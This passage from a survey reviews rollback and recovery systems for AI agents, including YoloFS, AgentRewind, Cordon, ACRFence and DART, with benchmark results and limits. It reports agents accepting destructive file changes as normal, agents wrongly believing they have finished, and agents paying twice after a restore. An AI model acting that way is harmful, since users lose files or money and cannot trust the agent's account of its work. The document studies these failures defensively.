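In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them:

- A deployment script copied the source code to another folder and deleted the original. The agent took this for normal deployment.
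- An installer replaced the project's settings with production defaults, which the agent considered "safe and expected".
- A repair tool reset two configuration files, and the agent assumed that these were the fixes it had asked for.

Zhong and colleagues count these three cases as harm prevented, because the real files were still intact and the user could reject the changes. But the test had no human users, so it does not show whether people would reject the changes. Someone who has just read that the new settings are safe might well commit them.

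The tasks also made damage easy to see. Each project had 10 to 41 lines of code, so a missing file stood out in a short list. An installation command in a real project can change thousands of files, and an agent or a user could easily overlook one deletion among them. A list of changed files is also less useful when the damage is inside a file that the agent was supposed to change, such as a customer list in which it split some names wrongly.

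### Fewer prompts, and a review at the end

Zhong and colleagues tested whether this kind of protection makes ordinary work fail. They ran 112 simple tasks, each with one file operation, such as copying a file or searching a folder. A program answered the prompts automatically and chose "don't ask again" whenever it could.

| | Tasks completed | Prompts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
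| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

Most of the reduction in prompts came from work inside the project, where YoloFS never prompted and plain Claude Code prompted 0.8 times per task. For files outside the project, YoloFS prompted 0.9 times per task and Claude Code 1.1 times. Codex needed as few prompts as YoloFS because its sandbox lets the agent write freely in the project, but those writes go straight to the real files.

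The count excludes the final review because the agent can finish without it. YoloFS therefore moves some of the user's work to the end of the session. A single list of actual changes is easier to judge than a series of commands, but only if the list is short. In a speed test based on Linux kernel development, the final commit covered more than 100,000 files, too many to check one by one.

In that test, YoloFS was as fast as Ext4, a standard Linux filesystem, apart from an extra 3.5 seconds for the commit. Its read and write speeds were within 2% of Ext4's. OverlayFS was 18% slower than YoloFS in the kernel test, and in another test it could not make more than about 50 snapshots.

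The read and write figures come from a 1 GB file that YoloFS had already staged, so they exclude the time taken to make the initial copy. YoloFS copies a whole file as soon as a command opens it for writing, even if the command changes only one line. It also keeps a separate version for each snapshot in which the file changed. If an agent works on a large database file, those versions could take up a lot of disk space.

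With YoloFS, two agents can work in the same folder because each sees only its own staged changes. YoloFS does not merge those changes, so if both agents edit `login.py`, someone has to combine the two versions.

### Restoring the conversation with the files

YoloFS restores only the files, not the agent's conversation. Keeping the conversation is useful right after a mistake, because it contains a record of what went wrong, but after a long series of failed attempts the outdated conversation can hinder the agent.

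Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, describe a system that restores both. It saves the conversation and the project files each time the model is about to respond. The file versions go into a git repository outside the project, much like the shadow repositories in coding products. An agent that thinks it is stuck can then go back as follows:

1. It calls a tool that lists up to 80 earlier points, with a summary of what the agent did after each one.
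2. It chooses a point and writes a note about what failed and what to try instead.
3. AgentRewind stops the agent, restores the files and the conversation to that point, adds the notes from all the rewinds so far, and starts the agent again.

AgentRewind takes the earlier part of the conversation from its log and does not run the commands in it again.

To test the system, Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each task has a hidden checklist of 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission, the agent learns only the first requirement its work does not meet, and can then try again. The run ends if five submissions in a row fail on the same requirement.

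The order of the steps matters in these tasks. In one of them, the agent has to remove leaked passwords from a project's git history and recover colleagues' commits that no longer belong to any branch. If it cleans the history first, it permanently deletes those commits.

The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed, averaged over three runs.

| What the agent does after a failed submission | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
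|---|---|---|
| Continues from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Starts again with notes from the failed attempts | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continues, while a second model blocks risky commands | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Continues or goes back with AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

AgentRewind did best with both models, although with GPT-5.4 mini its lead over restarting was not statistically significant. The poor result for blocking commands applies mainly to this setup, in which the second model was small and the system also blocked a command whenever it could not interpret that model's reply.

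One task shows why going back partway can be better than restarting. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair an astronomy library and then catalog a set of image files, leaving six deliberately malformed ones unchanged. The agent that could only continue from its current state repaired the library, then ran the catalog program with a wrong setting that overwrote the six files with valid images. It created new malformed files, but they did not match the originals.

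The agent that restarted got the original files back each time but lost its finished repairs, and it failed in all 26 of its restart attempts. With AgentRewind, the agent made the same mistake with the setting but then returned to the point just before it had run the catalog program. This kept the repairs and restored the six files, and the agent completed the task.

### Restoring only one of the two

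Zhuang and colleagues also switched off parts of AgentRewind to see which ones mattered. These results are for GPT-5.4:

| Version of AgentRewind | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Complete | 87.8% |
| Restores the files but not the conversation | 65.9% |
| Restores both but passes on no notes | 51.2% |
| Restores the conversation but not the files | 43.9% |

An agent that could not rewind completed 62.2%, more than two of the incomplete versions. When only the conversation is rewound, the agent works from a description of files that have since changed. Coding products such as Claude Code and Cline offer this option, which is risky unless the user knows that the files should stay as they are. An agent that rewinds without notes has no record of the failed attempt and may repeat it.

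### How far AgentRewind's results carry over

MettleBench favors systems that can return to an earlier state. Zhuang and colleagues accepted a task only if doing its steps in the wrong order made it fail, and many of the tasks involve commands whose effects are hard to reverse. However, they checked that each task can be solved without returning to an earlier state.

AgentRewind's advantage was much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark that other researchers built for general command-line work. Agents completed 83.1% of its 89 tasks with AgentRewind and 78.7% by continuing, a difference of about four tasks. Agents that restarted with notes completed only 70.8%, so that method is not always better than continuing.

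A checker also told the agents after each submission that something was still wrong, which is help most users cannot give. Zhuang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentRewind relies on outside checks of this kind to detect stalled runs. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished, like many of those in the SWE-Residual experiments, has no reason to return to an earlier state.

Agents often did not recover even after detecting that they had failed. Starting from 50 failed states, agents completed 30% of the tasks with AgentRewind and 8% without it.

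AgentRewind restores only the project folder, with some exceptions. It leaves password files such as `.env` as they are and deletes caches. If the project folder is a git repository, AgentRewind restores the files but not the `.git` folder, so it does not undo the agent's commits, hard resets or history rewrites. This is the usual layout for a coding project, but only 2 of the benchmark's 82 tasks have it.

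### Asking for a rollback

In AgentRewind, the agent decides when to roll back and how far. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) only lets the agent request a rollback. The agent calls a rollback tool and gives a reason, and a reviewer, which is the same model with different instructions, decides whether to approve the request.

The reviewer also checks the agent's progress on a schedule, which helps when the agent has not noticed that it is stuck. After each check that lets the agent continue, it sets an urgency *u* between 0 and 1, and the next check comes after

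4 + 4 × (1 − *u*) steps.

With an urgency of 0.75, for instance, the reviewer checks again after five steps, and with an urgency of 0 it waits for eight.

In one run, an agent tried to open an old spreadsheet with several programs, none of which was installed. It repeated an earlier command, got the same output and kept going without asking for a rollback. A scheduled check then triggered a rollback, after which the agent extracted the text directly from the file. The failed commands had not damaged anything, so the agent might have succeeded by changing its approach without a rollback.

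The reviewer's instructions are to let the agent continue if the agent can fix the obstacle, such as being in the wrong place. If the reviewer approves a rollback, the model first finds the stretch of steps that contains the cause, then picks the latest checkpoint in that stretch from before the mistake, so that the agent keeps as much good work as possible.

The rollback restores the environment and the conversation but keeps a separate memory of the goal, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved, and why the last attempt failed. This memory leaves out the agent's current situation because the rollback has just changed it.

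In one example, from a text game set in a house, the agent had to put a soap bottle on the toilet but put a spray bottle there instead. The rollback returned the spray bottle to its cabinet. The agent's memory still included the contents of the three cabinets it had searched, so it tried the countertop next and found the soap.

### Gains and wrong lessons

Yu and colleagues tested the method with three models on three benchmarks: ALFWorld, the household game; ScienceWorld, a similar game with science experiments; and GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and work with files. The method's average success rate was between 47.0% and 76.5%, depending on the model, which was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points above the best of the five other methods tested. On ScienceWorld, it rolled back about once per task.

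The method solved 50.7% of GAIA tasks with Qwen3.8-27B, the strongest of the three models. Reflexion, which restarts a failed task with a written lesson, did better, solving 52.6%.

As with AgentRewind, rollback and memory worked best together. On ScienceWorld, an agent using DeepSeek-V3 without any recovery method succeeded in 67.9% of tasks. The success rate was 69.4% with rollback alone, 70.5% with memory alone, and 76.8% with both. With the weakest model, Qwen3-14B, the success rates of these three versions were within three points of each other.

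These results provide little evidence about repairing a damaged computer, because none of the benchmarks consists of coding projects. In the two games, the program can restore a checkpoint by restarting the game and repeating the earlier moves. Repeating earlier actions is rarely safe on a real machine, where a repeated command may give a different result or affect something outside the machine. For GAIA, however, Yu and colleagues restored the files in the agent's workspace.

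They also describe runs in which the memory stored a wrong lesson. In the household game, an agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop, but it picked up a hand towel first. It could hold only one thing at a time, so whenever it tried to pick up something else, the game returned "Nothing happens." The reviewer concluded that the objects were at fault, and the memory then listed the right cloth as something the agent could not pick up.

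Only the fourth rollback returned the agent to the point before it had taken the towel. Its memory still contained the false entry about the cloth, and it immediately took the towel again. It ran out of steps after nine rollbacks, six of them to the same checkpoint. Notes in AgentRewind carry the same risk of recording something false, because the agent that made the mistake also writes the explanation.

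### Restoring running programs

Neither YoloFS nor AgentRewind restores running programs, so after a rollback a web server may still be running the code the user wanted to undo.

*DeltaBox* (2026) presents a sandbox that restores both files and the memory of running programs. It restores files by switching between OverlayFS layers without unmounting the filesystem. For programs, it uses CRIU, a Linux tool that saves a running program to disk so it can resume later, and also starts new copies from programs kept ready in memory. Because an agent's successive states are very similar, it saves only the differences between them.

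According to its title, *DeltaBox* can create a checkpoint or roll back to one in milliseconds. Someone who rolls back once after an accident would hardly notice the difference between that and a second. But the sandbox is mainly for tree search, in which a program tries many continuations from the same state, and for training agents by trial and error. In these uses, 1,000 rollbacks would take almost 17 minutes at one second each, but ten seconds at 10 milliseconds each.

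A search program can use a score for each attempt to decide which state to return to, but an agent working for a user usually has no such score. Zhong and colleagues point out that DeltaBox does not show which files each command changed, so the agent or the user would have to find the damage another way before rolling back.

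## Effects that a rollback cannot undo or may repeat

Restoring a machine does not undo external effects such as payments, emails and bookings, because other parties hold the records of them. If a user restores a machine to its state at ten o'clock, the bank will still have a record of a payment made at half past ten, but the machine may not. PocketOS had this problem in April 2026, when its restored database lacked customers whom Stripe was still billing. The experimental systems do not solve it either. AgentRewind, for example, restores nothing outside the project folder.

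An agent that continues from the restored state may also repeat what it has already done.

### One payment that becomes two

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent makes up a unique reference number, sends the payment, and then contacts a service that confirms receipts. The service returns a malformed reply and the agent crashes. The harness automatically restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the payment, and the agent pays again under a new reference number. With invented reference numbers, the records would look like this:

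| Moment | Agent's record | Bank's record |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | no payment | no payment |
| After the payment | $500 to Bob, reference 7f3a | $500 to Bob, reference 7f3a |
| After the rollback | no payment | $500 to Bob, reference 7f3a |
| After the second payment | $500 to Bob, reference c912 | $500 under 7f3a and $500 under c912 |

Bob now has $1,000. Both payments look valid to the bank, so the user may not notice the mistake until they check their balance.

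In ordinary software, a stable reference number makes a payment idempotent. If a program gets no answer from the bank, it resends the request with the same reference. If the bank has already completed the payment, it returns the earlier result without moving any more money. For this to work after a crash, the program saves the reference before sending the request, or computes it from something that does not change, such as an invoice number.

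In the example, the reference exists only in the agent's conversation, so the rollback removes it. The model then writes a new one, and the bank cannot match the two requests. Zheng and colleagues point out that the usual protections all rely on a program sending an identical request when it retries. A model may not, even at its least random setting, because small rounding differences in the hardware can change the text it writes.

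In one test, Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, made payments through a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. The agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The test was small and used only one model, but it shows that the bank's duplicate check did not prevent the second payments.

Restoring the conversation contributes to the problem because it removes the agent's only evidence that it has already paid. If the harness had restored only the files, the agent's prompt would still have contained the message confirming the payment. Even so, restoring both usually helps an agent repair its files.

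A developer could prevent this duplicate by having the payment tool compute the reference from the invoice number, so that the model never writes one. That works only if the payment has an invoice number or a similar identifier. If the tool used the recipient and the amount instead, it would also block a second $500 payment that the user intended to make.

### Duplicates in public bug reports

Zheng and colleagues also list at least 45 public reports of problems with tool calls and their side effects across 12 agent products and toolkits. Users of CrewAI, a toolkit for teams of agents, reported that a whole team ran twice and resent emails. Users of the automation tool n8n reported repeated charges after retries, and Claude Code users reported that a tool ran twice after they had approved it once.

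Some of the reports concern problems other than duplicates or rollbacks. Those about Cursor, for instance, describe an undo that reversed the work of unrelated agents. The list therefore can't be used to estimate how often an agent pays or sends something twice, but it shows that the problem is not confined to one product. A LangGraph maintainer confirmed that LangGraph can rerun steps when a task resumes, and called this architecturally difficult to fix. Google warns in the documentation for its agent toolkit that rewinding a session cannot undo external effects.

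### Holding external actions until the end

The safest external effect to roll back is one that has not happened yet. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, present a system that stages an agent's file changes and also holds back its messages, payments and other outside requests. It treats the whole task as one transaction:

1. The agent's file changes go into a separate copy of the workspace, and its outside requests go into an outbox.
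2. Cordon records which earlier results each change or request was based on.
3. When the task is finished, Cordon checks everything together against the user's policy and the permissions the agent has.
4. If the check succeeds, Cordon applies the file changes and sends the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

Checking the whole task can reveal problems that no single step shows. Suppose an agent reads server logs that contain a password, summarizes them, and posts the summary to a team chat. Each step is routine, but together they could expose the password. Cordon can hold the message because its records connect the message to the logs.

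Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks, including some in which a cleanup command deletes many files inside the workspace. An agent without protection carried out the harmful action every time. Simplified versions of existing defenses stopped it in 14 tasks, and Cordon stopped it in all 45. The perfect score is less impressive because the team that built Cordon also designed the tasks and did not test the actual competing products.

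In 15 trials based on five scripted failures, the task could always continue after Cordon's rollback. It could never continue after `git reset` alone, which typically left 73 differences in the files. When a command that removes untracked files was added to `git reset`, the task could continue in 12 of the 15 trials. The remaining failures involved changed file permissions, which git does not fully restore.

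When every approval request was granted, the risky tasks took an average of 31.4 seconds with Cordon and 25.6 seconds without it. Cordon made no clear difference to success on ordinary tasks from two other benchmarks.

Holding an action fails when the agent needs its result to continue. In the example with Bob, Cordon could keep the payment in the outbox, so a crash before the final check would leave no payment to undo. But the agent's next step was to confirm the receipt, which doesn't exist until the money moves. An agent that must order a part before entering the order number in a spreadsheet has the same problem. In these cases, the user has to split the task in two or let the first action go ahead early.

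Cordon cannot take back a request it has sent. If the computer crashes just after sending one, Cordon may be unable to determine whether the request arrived. It then resends the request only if it has evidence that the first attempt did not go through, and otherwise leaves the case for someone to review. Cordon also can't hold actions by tools that bypass it.

Browser agents have fewer opportunities to hold an action back, because a click on a live website takes effect immediately. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) notes that nobody can roll back a submitted form or a sent message. Some harnesses therefore use a second model to predict a click's effect before allowing it, though the prediction can be wrong.

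### Recording actions that have already happened

If an action has to take effect during the task, the harness can keep a record of it that survives a rollback. Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, which would log every irreversible tool call. When the agent makes a call after a restore, a small language model would compare it with the log. The model would ignore details that normally change, such as reference numbers and times, and compare those that express what the user wants, such as the amount and the recipient.

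If the agent tried to send Bob $500 again, ACRFence would return the bank's original response without contacting the bank, and the agent would continue as though it had just paid. If the agent tried to send the money to Carol instead, ACRFence would block the call, show the agent the earlier payment, and require it to explicitly start a separate branch. Starting a branch may be the right choice if the user rolled back because Bob was the wrong recipient, but Bob would still have the first $500.

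Zheng and colleagues have not yet implemented ACRFence, so the accuracy of the comparison is unknown. They acknowledge that the small model could misjudge a call. If it mistook a genuine second payment for a repeat, the agent would report a payment that never happened. It could also miss a repeat, and the agent could then still pay twice after starting a branch.

An agent can also reuse a user's approval after taking the action it was meant for. Suppose a user approves one payment, and the harness gives the agent a single-use token. After a crash, the harness may issue a second token for the same approval, and the agent could then make the payment twice. Shah and Kathrotia recommend counting how many times an agent has acted on an approval and keeping that count outside the prompt, where a rollback does not reset it.

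Their test system keeps such counts. It detected 118 of the faults planted in 120 runs, 20 of which reused an approval after a rollback. It raised no false alarms in 120 normal runs. The developers chose the six kinds of fault themselves, so real failures may be harder to detect.

### Compensating actions

When an unwanted action cannot be undone, the remaining option is to offset it with a new one. Database researchers have used this idea since 1987 in a pattern called a saga. A saga divides a long task into steps that take effect one at a time, and pairs each step with a compensating action. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order.

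For example, an agent might book a flight, reserve a room and then try to register for a conference. If the conference is full, the agent compensates by cancelling the room and then the flight. Unlike a database transaction, a saga lets other people see the bookings before it finishes, and compensation rarely restores everything. The airline may charge a cancellation fee, and the hotel may have turned another guest away.

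SagaLLM, a system by Chang and Geng (2025), applies the pattern to plans that several agents carry out together. It saves checkpoints, has separate agents check the work, and automatically runs compensating actions when a step fails, according to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information between tasks. Ding and colleagues object that this approach assumes every step has a compensating action and that the system can reconstruct the earlier state.

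Many actions cannot be adequately compensated for. The sender of an email can send a correction but cannot make the recipient forget the first message. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that any rule allowing an agent to take an external action should also specify how to compensate for it. Developers would then at least have to notice beforehand when they have no way to do so. According to the paper, current production systems are further from its design on this point than on any other, although ordinary workflow tools such as AWS Step Functions already support sagas (sequences of steps with compensating actions to run if a later step fails).

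Compensation is harder when several agents work at once. If a second agent has already booked a taxi to the hotel, cancelling the room leaves the taxi going to the wrong place. The compensating action can also be repeated by mistake, just like the original. An agent that asks the bank to return Bob's extra $500, crashes, and asks again under a new reference number may get $1,000 back. Someone also has to notice that the second payment was a mistake before the agent can ask for it back.

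### Checking what depends on the discarded step

When one part of a long task fails, repeating only that part saves time, but this is safe only if nothing that remains in place depends on the discarded result. *DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that first reads three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, then picks a time and sends invitations. The calendar data later turns out to have been out of date. The harness can easily go back and repeat the first part, but the invitations have already gone out, perhaps for a time when nobody is free.

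Before it restores a checkpoint, DART identifies the part that failed and checks whether a later part has already used its result. It also checks whether the rollback would go back past an action that the developers marked as irreversible. It then restores the latest safe checkpoint. If there is none, it blocks the partial rollback and repeats the whole task. In the meeting example, it would block the rollback because the invitations depend on the proposed times.

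Yang and colleagues tested DART on navigation, form-based scheduling and fault diagnosis. When later work had already taken effect, going back to the start of the failed part never succeeded. DART and a complete rerun always succeeded, but DART repeated much less work. In the scheduling cases, it typically repeated one action and took about a second, compared with 29 actions and 35 seconds for a complete rerun. LangGraph's own checkpoints failed in the comparable scheduling cases but worked in the navigation cases.

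In a separate check of 47 recoveries, DART allowed 35 rollbacks and blocked 12. The reviewers found no unsafe rollbacks among those allowed and no needless blocks. However, 35 cases are too few to rule out that several percent of allowed rollbacks are unsafe.

A complete rerun may be unsafe when a task has external effects, although Yang and colleagues call it always safe. In their own example, a rerun would send everyone a second invitation, possibly for a different time, and the first would remain in their calendars unless the rerun also cancelled it.

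DART also needs a task with clearly defined parts, and people must review the parts' dependencies and irreversible actions in advance. Zhuang and colleagues argue that this limits its use for open-ended agents, which choose their steps as they work. DART does not look for unnoticed errors, either.

### Deciding whether a restore is safe

*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that gives an exact answer for tasks with fully specified rules. In the paper's example, an agent buys one laptop for a school from supplier L or supplier R. The agent saves a checkpoint, the school approves one purchase, and the agent authorizes a payment to R. The agent then restores the checkpoint to look at L's offer. The restored workspace contains no record of the approval or the payment, so an agent that relied on it might ask for approval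 again or pay both suppliers.

The checker instead uses a record that the agent cannot change. Before it allows a restore, it needs to know:

- the steps of the task and the results that the task must still be able to reach;
- which tool calls refer to the same real action;
- what the harness has already authorized, and how far each call has got;
- which rules apply to a call that is in progress during the restore.

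It then lists every way to finish the task within the rules and removes any that could make a required result impossible later. If none are left, it rejects the request and supplies a proof. In the laptop example, a repeated request for approval after the restore would reuse the school's earlier decision. The rules would also forbid a payment to L because the harness has already authorized one to R.

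The paper's detailed examples, one accepted and one rejected, are of a fork, in which the agent splits its work into alternative branches, but the same safety condition applies to a restore. Suppose the school has approved the purchase, and the agent, which has not yet paid anyone, asks for one branch for each supplier. If the school's rules allow either supplier, the checker accepts the fork because both purchases can still be completed. If the rules exclude supplier R, the checker rejects the whole fork rather than dropping the branch for R, because dropping it would change what the agent had asked for.

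The checker's answer can also go out of date. If another branch uses the school's approval after the checker accepts a restore but before the restore takes effect, the harness has to check again, and the checker may now reject the restore.

The double payment lacks the second item on the list. A log may contain both requests to pay Bob, but if it doesn't link them to the same intended payment, the checker can't tell a retry from a new payment. The paper proves that two records with the same calls and authorizations can require opposite answers if these links differ.

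A proof checker has verified the core of the method, but only for tasks that match its formal description. Someone has to write the school's purchasing rules correctly, and every tool call has to go through the harness. These conditions are realistic for a fixed purchasing process, but much less so for a coding agent that can run any command.

### Rollback in research on persistent agents

Ding and colleagues examined 435 works for their survey and found that only 27 offered any form of rollback, compared with 269 that dealt with retrieving stored information. The survey separates three kinds of rollback:

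- Internal rollback restores the agent's own stored information, for instance by removing a false fact from its memory.
- Workflow rollback compensates for the completed steps of an unfinished task, as SagaLLM does.
- External rollback reverses an effect that has already reached the outside world, such as a payment.

The survey does not count the three separately, but describes external rollback as even rarer than the total suggests. The 27 is an estimate. When a second person classified 236 of the works, the two classifications agreed on only 11 of the 19 works that at least one of them marked as offering rollback. An error of that size would not close the gap between 27 and 269. The survey also covers research, including benchmarks and other surveys, so the figure doesn't mean that only 6% of agents have an undo command.

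Even internal rollback can be incomplete. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which the model's server kept temporary data from an abandoned attempt, although its text was no longer in the prompt. The leftover data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, and rebuilding the server's temporary data fixed all 25.

Ding and colleagues also write that none of the 27 works reports how often recovery succeeds or what resources it takes. That seems too strong, because their survey discusses a system that matches Cordon, whose developers measured both in 15 trials. But those trials were short and scripted, and restoring files is the easier part of recovery. They don't indicate how often a user could get a mistaken payment back.
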